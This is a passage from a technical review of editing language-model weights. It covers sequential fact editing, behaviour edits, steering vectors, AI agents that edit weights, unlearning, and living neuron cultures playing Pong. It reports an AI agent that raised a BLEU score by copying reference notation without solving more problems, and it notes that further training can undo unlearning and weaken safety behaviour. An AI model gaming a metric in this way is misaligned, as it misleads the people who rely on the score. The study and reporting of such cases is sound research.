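The same shift can therefore be negligible in one direction and very large in another. With 10,000 recorded states and a shift of 0.001, a strong direction with s = 100 has a typical component of 1, so R is 0.001. A weak direction with s = 0.001 has a typical component of 0.00001, so R is 100, meaning the edit moves the state by 100 times its typical component in that direction.

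Later layers then receive states unlike those received in training. Ren and colleagues argue that this can disturb how the states lie relative to one another, and that the disturbance can spread through the rest of the network. If every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. The argument holds even if weak directions have no special meaning and the edits aren't designed to target them, because even a small stray component along one is large compared with what is normally there.

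The account rests on three assumptions:

- The singular values are very uneven, with a tail of extremely weak directions.
- Each edit is small enough for its effect to be roughly proportional to the weight change.
- The directions themselves stay nearly fixed over a short run of edits.

Ren and colleagues call their framework "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". Their measurements support its first assumption. At layer 20 of the Llama model, the largest singular value was 537.5 and the smallest about 0.000007.

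The third assumption fails quickly with ROME. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. With ROME, agreement was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, the same range in which reliability collapsed. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after the full sequence. They reason that this drift makes the actual damage worse than the formula predicts. That is plausible, but it also means the formula describes the lead-up to a collapse better than the collapse itself.

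The evidence that R measures harm is weaker. After a single AlphaEdit edit, R exceeded 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in most of the layers examined. The same happened in a reasoning model whose mathematical ability survived 100 such edits. A high R alone therefore can't identify the point of breakdown, and Ren and colleagues present it as a sign of risk. Some of the measured shift may not come from the edits. In the reasoning model, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND all moved the state at layer 30 by an average of 7.19 or 7.20, although they compute their changes differently and MEND edits different layers from the others.

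Across stages of editing, a higher R was correlated with lower reliability for ROME (rank correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be chance. But R and damage both tend to grow as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test would compare how long networks last under edits of equal size that do and do not reach the weak directions.

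### Scores after the full sequence

The case against repeated weight edits doesn't depend on this theory. The table gives Ren and colleagues' percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full ZsRE sequence. SCR, the search system, leaves the weights unchanged and adds relevant facts to the prompt. GRACE and WISE store edits in a separate memory or in added weights.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
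|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| WISE | 2.84 | 2.46 | 10.30 | 2.35 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

SCR beat every weight-editing method on all four measures, with its largest lead in portability. With AlphaEdit, the model retained most of the edited facts but could rarely do more than repeat them.

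AlphaEdit's results also depend heavily on its settings. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues raised its penalty on large weight changes tenfold. Reliability after a single edit fell from 87% to 65%, but reliability after the full sequence rose from 37% to 67%. Someone who tunes the method on single edits could choose a setting that performs worse after many edits. On Llama 2 and Mistral, two other models of about seven billion weights, AlphaEdit scored at or near zero after the full sequence with either setting.

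### How much damage does a low locality score show?

The Llama model's locality score fell from 14.26% before editing to 8.38% after AlphaEdit, which suggests that it gave about 59% as many correct answers as before. The score was low even before editing because Ren and colleagues' main measure counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, and the model didn't know most of the answers. Their reasoning model also scored only 15.50% before any edits.

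Ren and colleagues also compared the edited model's exact output with the original. After sequential editing, AlphaEdit reproduced 1.3% of the original answers word for word, SCR 46%, WISE 67% and GRACE 100%. This measure can overstate the damage, because it counts a harmless change of wording as a failure. It also changes the ranking, since SCR had the best score for correct answers but altered more than half of the outputs.

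Damage is easier to see on tests where the original model scores higher. Before editing, the Llama model correctly answered 30% of unrelated questions in the WikiData-counterfact collection and 57% in ELKEN. After the full sequences of edits, AlphaEdit had reduced these scores to 1% and 20%. Editing therefore did damage the model, although the low ZsRE score exaggerates the damage unless it is compared with the score before editing.

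### Models that reason before they answer

The reasoning model in these tests was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its thinking before it answers. AlphaEdit reached 46% reliability on it after sequential ZsRE edits, and SCR reached 90%. Ren and colleagues found that weight edits could make the model begin with the new answer, but its written reasoning often led back to the old one.

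One edit was meant to make the model answer "Hornax" when asked which constellation contains the star Tau Herculis. The model started with Hornax, treated it as the star's name, and answered Hercules, which is correct. Another edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model wrote Dagobert, rejected that answer, and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king. Eteocles is a figure from Greek myth, so this answer was neither the edited one nor the true one. In a third case, the model drifted off the question and discussed a film.

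These are selected cases, with no count of how often each failure occurs. The edits also inserted false claims, and users would want a model to check a strange claim against everything else it has learned. But the same checking could defeat a true correction, because the edit changes one fact and leaves in place all the knowledge that supported the old answer.

Mathematical ability held up much better, at least with AlphaEdit. The table gives the reasoning model's average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

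| Method | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

On three broader tests of science and general knowledge, AlphaEdit's average fell only from 54.2% to 52.9% after 100 edits, so repeated editing does not always destroy reasoning. But AlphaEdit's portability was low, which means that a model can keep its general reasoning skill and still be unable to reason with the facts an editor has added.

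### AlphaEdit beyond its original tests

The AlphaEdit paper tested up to 3,000 sequential edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 on CounterFact, in batches of 100. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
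| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

The test has two possible outcomes, so random guessing would score about 50%. All four models had fallen to near that level by 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that by then the method may have run out of directions in which it can write without disturbing protected keys.

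GPT-J's recovery does not fit this explanation well, because accumulated damage should not repair itself as editing continues. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. A fault in the evaluation might also help explain why four models scored within about one percentage point of each other at 5,000 edits. GPT-J declined only gradually on general language tasks.

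Other tests of Llama 3 8B show a lasting decline. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from about 0.6 out of 1 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after the 5,000th edit. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after that point.

Even 2,000 edits may cause damage that probability-based scores don't show. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models produced incoherent text, although those scores matched the published ones. Part of the problem was the code that generates text. Replacing it brought the unedited model's scores closer to the published values, but the edited model's text remained incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible.

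AlphaEdit may not work at all on some networks. It successfully changed fewer than 1% of ZsRE answers on Gemma 2, which rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the running total. This rescaling may break the assumption that a change to the matrix reaches the rest of the network unaltered. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, which combines several weight matrices into one, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance on CounterFact, so that failure is weaker evidence against the method.

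Batch size also matters because a single change to the weights can apply many edits, so an edit count means little without the number of separate changes. Suresh and Hariharan made 5,000 edits with only 50 changes to the weights. When Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time to a version of Llama 3, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 2,000.

### Keeping the total change bounded

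Liu and colleagues started from the observation that a batch of 10,000 edits can leave a model in good condition when the same edits made one by one ruin it. They therefore looked for a way to make edits singly and still arrive at the weights that one large batch would have produced. With the constants that balance old and new knowledge left out, their update can be written as

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ A⁻¹, where A = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + … + kkᵀ

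Here W is the matrix after all earlier edits, k is the new key, and C₀ summarises the original keys. A is a running total over all edited keys, including the new one, so the editor does not have to store the whole edit history.

MEMIT with protection for earlier edits also uses A, but its v is different. Sequential methods usually use the already edited network to calculate the shift a new fact needs, then add that shift to the earlier edits. Liu and colleagues calculate the target from the original network, then add only what the current matrix still lacks.

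In a worst case, every edit has the same key, of length one, and requires a shift of one unit in the same direction. The table shows how far the final weights are from the original ones when C₀ is the identity.

| Number of edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier edits | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
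| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

In the first two methods, each request starts from the edited network, so the target keeps moving away. The total grows in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier ones, and roughly with the logarithm of that number if it protects them. In the batch-equivalent method, the target stays fixed and the total never exceeds one unit. Liu and colleagues proved limits of these three kinds for edits in general. They also tested methods that trim each weight change after computing it, including the hypersphere method, which protects the main directions of the weight matrix. With these methods, a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits lasted only a few hundred edits longer.

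The main test consisted of 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave the new answer for 98.8% of edited prompts after 1,000 edits and for 91.3% after 10,000. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5% over the same period. On ZsRE, 90.9% of edits and 84.5% of rewordings still worked after all 10,000 edits. These results are strong evidence that collapse within 10,000 edits is avoidable.

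The results are less impressive by other measures. After 10,000 edits on CounterFact, only 49% of reworded prompts produced the new answer, and the score for unrelated prompts was 8.8%, down from 11.3% after 1,000 edits. The tests checked which answer the model rated most probable and how well it did general tasks such as classifying sentences. They did not cover the consequences of a new fact, on which AlphaEdit did so badly in Ren and colleagues' tests.

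The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the keys extend at least a minimum distance in every direction, and the fixed limit becomes very high if that minimum is tiny. The weights in one layer of Qwen were still growing slowly at the 10,000th edit. The editor has to keep a copy of the original weights, and rounding errors can build up. Exact equivalence fails for methods such as the original MEMIT, in which changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, though Liu and colleagues report that their method still performs well in such cases.

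Matching a batch also means that the order of the edits makes no difference. If an editor records a new prime minister and later records a successor, the formula stores a compromise between the two under one key. To avoid this, the editor would first have to remove the outdated fact from the running totals.

### Storing new facts outside the original weights

Side memories avoid most of this accumulation by leaving the original weights alone. GRACE stores keys and values in a codebook and uses them to alter the network's internal state while the network runs. Ren and colleagues found that its reliability hardly fell over many edits. On Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, it was 47.8% for single edits and 47.4% after the full ZsRE sequence. But GRACE hardly generalises. On Llama 3.1, the edited model gave the new answer to 60% of edited questions and to fewer than 3% of rewordings, which is about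 the unedited model's rate for rewordings.

WISE puts new facts into a side network with its own weights. Its reliability on Llama 3.1 was 3% even after a single edit, so accumulated edits did not cause its failure there. Its fairly good locality score on that model partly reflects how little it changed. It did better on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, with a reliability of 31% for single edits and 15% after the full sequence.

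SCR, which stores its facts as text, also became less reliable as they accumulated, falling from 97% with 10 facts to 85% with 1,000. This happened because the right fact became harder to find, not because the model changed. With 1,000 stored facts, reliability was 76% when the model was given only the best match and 91% when it was given the best five.

Retrieval does not always outperform editing the weights. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, SCR's reliability was 49%, compared with 68% for ROME. Search also worked poorly in Thede and colleagues' cancer-treatment tests, where the texts were longer and more technical than ZsRE's short statements.

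SCR also slows the answer to every question, even those unrelated to an edit. Ren and colleagues measured about 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 stored facts, compared with 0.83 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. Storing a fact took almost no time, while each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds. At these speeds, AlphaEdit takes less time overall once users have asked more than about 15 questions per edit, which would happen quickly on a busy service. The time saved is worthwhile only if the edited model's answers are good enough.

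Weight edits make SCR less effective when the two approaches are combined. After the full ZsRE sequence, SCR reached a portability of 27% with a model edited by AlphaEdit, compared with 46% with the unedited model. The edited model was worse at using a new fact even when that fact was in its prompt.

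## Can editing change a behaviour or remove an ability, as well as a fact?

ROME can find the key for a fact because the fact's subject is named at a known place in the prompt. A behaviour, such as being rude or inventing sources, has no such subject, and very different prompts can bring it out, so there is no single key to record. There may also be no fixed answer to write in, since someone who wants a model to stop being rude does not want the same polite reply every time. Editing a small share of a network's weights has still changed behaviours. Permanently removing knowledge or an ability has proved harder.

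### Invented package names

Programmers ask language models which software packages to use, and the models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then publish harmful software under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to stop three models, each with about seven or eight billion weights, from inventing packages.

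In one prompt, they asked Llama 3.1 for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather centre. The model named two real packages, cffi and iris, and two invented ones, ecmwfr and pyeawr. An editor therefore has to change part of an answer and keep the rest, without knowing which names the model will give in response to the next prompt.

The researchers gave each model every prompt five times and kept the prompts for which more than half the answers contained an invented name, which left between 609 and 1,134 per model. They edited with 50 prompts at a time and set aside several hundred others for testing. The table shows results for Llama 3.1, as percentages, on prompts not used in the editing. DINM is an editing method for making models less toxic, and BOUND is the researchers' own method.

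| Method | Answers with an invented name | Answers with a real package | Invented share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84 | 82 | 43 |
| ROME | 16 | 1 | 43 |
| MEMIT | 74 | 83 | 39 |
| DINM | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 56 | 83 | 35 |
| BOUND | 40 | 84 | 20 |

After the ROME edit, the model almost stopped naming packages, although ROME's result in the first column looks very good. Of the names the model still gave, 43% were invented, the same share as before. The comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage, because ROME needs a subject and a short new answer, and here it was given a whole request and a list of packages. It still shows what happens when someone uses a fact editor to change a behaviour.

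BOUND first looks for the matrices that most affect the choice between real and invented names. It computes a risk score at the start of the answer:

R = preference for invented names − λ × preference for real names

where λ sets how much the real names count. For each matrix in attention and the MLP layers, BOUND multiplies every weight by the rate at which R changes with it, and averages the sizes of these products. It then picks the five matrices with the highest averages and trains an addition to each:

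W′ = W + 2BA

Here B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so the addition is a sum of eight rank-one changes. BOUND selects where to edit, and training sets the new values. This training makes real packages more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalises changes to the model's predictions on a set of other prompts.

Averaged over the three models, the share of package names that were invented fell from 44% to 15% on new prompts, and slightly more answers contained a real package. The invented share also fell, but by less, on related tasks: by about a third when the models wrote installation commands and by 13% when they wrote code. Most scores on a standard programming test changed by no more than two percentage points.

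Liu and colleagues also compared editing their chosen matrices with editing random ones, a kind of control that Wang and Veitch's work on attention heads suggests is needed. In a smaller test, 22% of package names were still invented after editing five random matrices, compared with 15% after editing the chosen ones. Fewer answers contained a real package after the random edits. Choosing which matrices to edit therefore helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on that choice. The scores also count any existing package as real, even if it is useless for the job.

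### Adding and subtracting what training changed

Fine-tuning can show what a behaviour looks like in the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a network on examples of a behaviour and then subtracted the old weights from the new ones. They called the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original + λτ

where θ stands for all the network's weights. A positive λ adds the behaviour and a negative λ takes it away. If fine-tuning on toxic text raises one weight from 0.9 to 1.1, then τ is 0.2 for that weight, and subtracting it gives 0.7.

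Subtraction works only if reversing a change to the weights roughly reverses its effect. This isn't guaranteed in a network with many layers, but subtraction worked quite well in tests. Subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic text it produced from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

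A task vector can change every weight, so it does not show where a behaviour is stored. It also works only on networks that share the same starting weights, because two networks trained separately can arrive at the same ability with different weights. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with edits computed by programs that a language model had written. Copying a finished edit into an independently trained network did not reproduce the improvement, but rerunning the program on that network's own weights did.

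### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

The signal behind Golden Gate Claude is an example of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that an operator adds to a layer's activity while the network runs. It seems quite different from an edit, but it can be equivalent to one. Suppose a layer computes Wk + b, where b is a bias, meaning a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds to every output. Adding a steering vector s at every step gives

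(Wk + b) + s = Wk + (b + s)

The result is the same as changing the bias from b to b + s. An editor can make that change once and save the file, and the network then runs without further intervention.

Many recent language models have no biases. There is a way round this if one entry of the key, k_c, stays close to a constant value μ. Adding s/μ to the column of W that this entry multiplies gives

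W′k = Wk + (k_c/μ)s ≈ Wk + s

This is a rank-one change, as in ROME, but it depends on an entry that is always active instead of a subject's key, so it affects every prompt.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that training can produce this kind of edit without anyone designing it. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 mathematics problems and got 15% right. Syed ranked the weights by how strongly the training error depended on them, then trained only the highest-ranked weights on correct answers that the model had written with its reasoning mode off.

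| Weights changed | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Where the edit was made mattered a great deal when it changed 1,398 weights, but very little when it changed a hundred times as many. Even the largest edit changed only 0.016% of the network, so an edit to a tiny share of the network can still be too large to show where a behaviour is located.

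Nearly two-thirds of the weights in the middle edit lay in four columns in the first three layers. Each of those columns multiplies an unusually steady entry, so changing the column is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector. The steadiest entry averaged −2.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Syed trained these four columns alone, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors added to the original model, one per layer. On 96 problems, the vectors gave 46% accuracy and the edited weights 43%, compared with 12% for the unedited model. The two models still differed, since the one with vectors finished its reasoning on 57 problems and the edited one on 69. Fixed vectors also explain only part of the larger edit, because its weights outside the four columns had a considerable effect by themselves.

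The edit added little reasoning ability. The original model got 41% of the problems right with its reasoning mode off, about as many as the edited model got with reasoning on. The benefit did not extend to programming problems, where the edited model finished its reasoning less often than the original. Syed is the sole author and tested one small model, but the study's controls are stronger than those in many larger studies.

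### Edits that act only when a unit fires

The same algebra allows an edit that is inactive most of the time. Each unit in the middle of an MLP layer has an activity a and its own column d in W₂, and it adds a × d to the layer's output. If an editor changes d to d + δ, the layer also adds a × δ. When the unit is inactive, a is zero and the edit has no effect. If a unit fired only before formulas, δ would act as a steering vector only there. But a unit often contributes to several unrelated features, and the edit then affects all of them.

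An earlier repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B took this form. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, examine the small model's weights and write a change without gradient descent. Astra altered the columns of 64 units in each of two MLP layers, 131,072 weights in all. Syed worked out what the change does:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where W holds the 64 columns in one layer and u is a direction of length one. The part of each column that lies along u becomes −5 times what it was, so the units push the opposite way and harder. Before the edit, they wrote 40% to 56% more along u when the model was looping than when it finished normally, which means the correction is stronger when the model needs it.

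With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model got 52% of the problems right with Astra's edit and 46% with Syed's. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it got 7% right with Astra's edit and 40% with Syed's, because with Astra's edit it still reasoned at great length. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's largest one at half strength raised the score to 62% at the longer limit. At full strength the combination scored only 50%, because the model tended to stop too soon. Two behavioural edits can therefore complement each other, but only at a strength found by testing.

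### An AI agent that prunes and edits

Takehi and colleagues did not compare Astra's edit with random edits of the same size. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for edits by another AI agent, a program in which a language model plans the work and runs code. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to edit a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. It could change up to 131,072 weights and check its edits up to 50 times on a small set of problems. The researchers then tested the final versions of the model on two sets of problems that the agent had never seen.

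The first task was to improve a model's answers to differential equations, as measured by BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference. In three runs the agent raised the score by 24% to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another. Random edits of the same size in the same layers had almost no effect. But the share of correct solutions to the first type stayed about the same, at 76% to 83% on the first hidden set compared with 81% before. The agent had taught the model to write formulas in the style of the reference answers, for instance with braces around every subscript. In all three runs the agent had worked out for itself that BLEU depends on notation, and its task did not require more correct solutions. When the researchers made one of the edits 50% stronger, the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%, but the score was still higher than the original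 model's.

One of these edits built a condition into the weights. The agent trained a simple detector on 85 units in the last layer to recognise the moment just before a choice about braces. It then wrote the same direction into the output columns of all 85 units, scaled by how much each unit contributed to the detector, so that the edit pushes the model towards braces when the detector responds. The model did not follow a prompt instruction to use the same notation.

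Editing produced a real improvement on a second task. The model had to label short comments with one of seven emotions, but named a valid label only 39% of the time and often answered "sympathetic", which was not on the list. In two of three runs, the agent changed the output weights of the seven label words so that each word's score reflected the information about the comment already present in the network's internal state. In the third run, it wrote a similar classifier into the last MLP layer.

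| Version | Correct labels, first hidden set | Correct labels, second hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8% | 14% |
| Edit that only forces a valid label | 17% | not tested |
| Random directions in the same weights | 17% | not tested |
| Agent's edits, three runs | 39–45% | 45–48% |
| Standard regression in the same weights | 42% | 46% |

The controls show that the gain came mostly from reading out the emotion, since forcing a valid label brought accuracy only slightly above the 14% expected from guessing. The last row shows that a standard statistical method did as well as the agent when given the weights to change. The agent's contribution was to find the place and form of the edit, but Koltcov and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary search would have found them too.

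They also asked the agent to delete as many MLP units as possible without lowering the equation scores by more than 0.01. Two runs removed 12.5% and 15% of the units and passed on both hidden sets. Each run removed more than 30,000 units, but only 86 were the same in both, so there is no single set of spare units. A third run removed 22% and narrowly failed on one hidden set, where correct solutions to the first type of equation fell from 81% to 68%.

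On the emotion task, deleting units caused damage that the chosen measure did not detect, because the measure was based only on which of the seven labels the model gave the highest probability. One version with 21% of its units deleted passed on both hidden sets, but when it wrote its own answers to the first set, it named one of the seven emotions only 2% of the time.

### How reliable are AI editors?

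A wider comparison suggests that such successful repairs are not yet routine. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave five AI models 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing or compressing a network's weights. The AI models could analyse the weights, but they could not use gradient descent and could run the network only within strict limits. A repair lost a fifth of its score for every 10% drop in the network's other abilities.

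On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 out of 1. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57, but it skipped the four tasks about models that loop while reasoning. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models that tried them on none. The scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them. Koltcov's agent could use gradients and had full access to the network, which may explain much of its greater success.

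WeightBench also mixed repairable faults with requests for knowledge the network had never learned, and treated those requests as impossible to meet with a small edit. The three Claude models did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. The distinction matters because the small edits that worked in the studies by Syed and by Koltcov and colleagues used abilities the network already had.

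A successful edit does not prove that the editor understood the network either. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit that improves a score may have been found by search. In the original experiments by Takehi and colleagues, the AI editor could not tell from the weights alone which of two models flattered its users, but it could after looking at their attention patterns. An edit can also fit the test too closely. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI-written edits worked across different wordings only when the editor knew that those wordings would count.

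### Editing compared with unlearning

Unlearning aims to leave a network without a given piece of knowledge or ability, for example because it is private or dangerous. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, describe editing and unlearning as one problem. In both cases, the editor looks for weights that make this total small:

error on prompts that should change + λ₁ × drift on prompts that should not + λ₂ × size of the weight change

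The error measures the distance from a new answer in editing, and from a neutral response that favours no answer in unlearning.

The researchers compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with one billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged knowledge about biology, economics, history and physics in levels, from broad concepts, such as what the DNA double helix is, to details, such as when scientists discovered it. They changed items at each level, using one to 10,000 training examples. A larger language model judged the open-ended answers, and the table shows how often it found each kind of failure, in per cent.

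| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20 | 35 |
| Change spreads to related knowledge | 35 | 15 |
| New contradictions | 30 | 12 |
| Worse on unrelated tasks | 18 | 10 |
| Worse at following instructions | 22 | 18 |
| More invented claims | 5 | 4 |

On this evidence, editing changed too much and unlearning changed too little. Part of the difference may reflect how strongly each method was set to enforce its change, since enforcing a change more strongly generally protects everything else less. With only one main method of each kind, it is hard to attribute the difference to editing and unlearning themselves.

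There are other reasons for caution. In the experiments, ReLearn trained the models to give a new answer instead of steering them towards a neutral response, which makes it closer to a second editing method than to removal. Many of the multiple-choice scores are also near the 25% that guessing would produce. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 25% on the changed knowledge after ten examples and ReLearn about 17%, which is little evidence of whether either method worked. Luo and colleagues also state in one place that edits spread too far mainly from broad concepts, and in another that they do so mainly from details.

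### Does removed knowledge come back?

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They trained models further after unlearning, then asked about removed facts that were not in the new training data and could not be guessed from it. If a model can answer again, the fact must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

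The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in the original training. Deeb and Roger also found that a common shortcut, testing unlearning on facts that were first added by fine-tuning, can make unlearning look more durable than it is. Such facts seem easier to remove permanently than facts from the original training, which are the ones people usually care about.

Later tests support the same conclusion. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Small weight changes can also weaken a model's safety training, so people who edit a model also need to retest its safety behaviour.

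Removal may be so fragile because an edit can override the original answer at a later layer without erasing it, as in the earlier example of Seattle and Rome. Further training then only has to weaken the override, which is much easier than learning the fact again.

If this is right, editing the place where the fact enters the network's activity should help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Most localisation methods pick out any part that strongly affects the answer, including parts that only pass it on. Guo and colleagues looked for the MLP layers that look up a fact about a subject and add it to the running total, and changed only their weights. They tried this in several models, on facts about which sport an athlete plays and on CounterFact.

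Removal by this method held up better than removal by the alternatives when the researchers changed the form of the question or the answer. The models also regained less of the knowledge with further training, and there were fewer side effects. This is some of the best evidence that localisation can be useful. It does not conflict with Hase and colleagues' tracing results, because that work mainly tested whether the model's answer changed straight after the edit.

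The knowledge was harder to bring back, but this does not prove that it was gone. These were also simple facts with a named subject, the kind whose recall researchers understand best. An ability such as programming has no single subject to look up and probably depends on many mechanisms, so there may be no single place where an edit could remove it. Some researchers therefore prepare for removal during the original training instead.

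## What neural hardware can be grown today, and can its connections be read and set?

Every edit described so far changed numbers in a file, which grown neural hardware doesn't have. Cultures of living neurons have learned simple tasks, but the electrodes beneath them can't read or set a chosen synapse. Non-living networks of fibres or wires are easier to measure, though only the simplest give access to each connection.

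### Growing neurons on an electrode array

Human neurons for these devices usually start as skin or blood cells from a donor. Laboratories turn them into stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely, and then into neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues turned stem cells into neurons by blocking two of the chemical signals that steer the cells' development. After about a month they moved the cells to a chip, where they became widely active around day 80. A faster method, which switches on a single gene, produced active neurons in two to three and a half weeks. The team also took neurons directly from mouse embryos.

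The neurons settle and connect on a multielectrode array, a chip with a flat surface covered in tiny metal contacts called electrodes. An electrode records a brief voltage spike when a nearby neuron fires, and it can deliver a small pulse that makes nearby neurons fire. Kagan and colleagues' chip had 26,400 electrodes on eight square millimetres and could read 1,024 of them at once. Only eight delivered pulses, because the chip could not control more independently in the layout the researchers wanted.

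### Teaching a culture to play Pong

Kagan and colleagues connected their system, DishBrain, to a version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrodes stimulated the culture, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Software compared the firing in two other regions of the chip and moved the paddle up or down according to which was more active. The researchers used the same regions for every culture, so the neurons had to change their activity to suit the game.

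After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered four seconds of higher-voltage pulses at random places and times, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. This scheme comes from the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's co-authors. According to the theory, nervous systems act to make their input more predictable, so random pulses should discourage whatever activity came before them.

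The first experiment compared the opening five minutes of each of 399 sessions with the next fifteen. Rallies became longer with mouse and human neurons, but not with chips that held fluid and no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball, or a simulation driven by noise. Human cultures began worse than most of the controls, which accounts for part of their improvement, but they ended better than every control.

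A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time only when they received both predictable and random pulses. Cultures that received silence and a restart after a miss did somewhat better than those whose ball bounced on, but they did not improve over time. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for cultures to improve without consequences for missing it.

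The improvement did not clearly carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. In that respect, the training was more like the temporary signal behind Golden Gate Claude than a saved edit.

### Did the neurons learn, and what changed?

The paper's use of the word "sentience" drew the most criticism. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feelings, but many readers would take the word to mean more. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal to the claims of both sentience and intelligence. *Playing Brains* discusses the ethical questions such claims raise.

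The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of computing in physical materials, accepts DishBrain as a demonstration of goal-directed learning. But Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of stimulation differed between their conditions, so some of the difference in behaviour could come from the pulses rather than from their link to the game. They suggest separating these effects by delaying the feedback or disconnecting it from the culture's actions.

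The researchers inferred plasticity from changes in which parts of the culture fired together, without measuring the synapses. They suggest that predictable pulses stabilise synapses while random ones disrupt them, but a temporary change in how easily some neurons fire could produce part of the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that a culture's behaviour can change, but it doesn't show which connections changed, or whether any did for long.

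### The CL1

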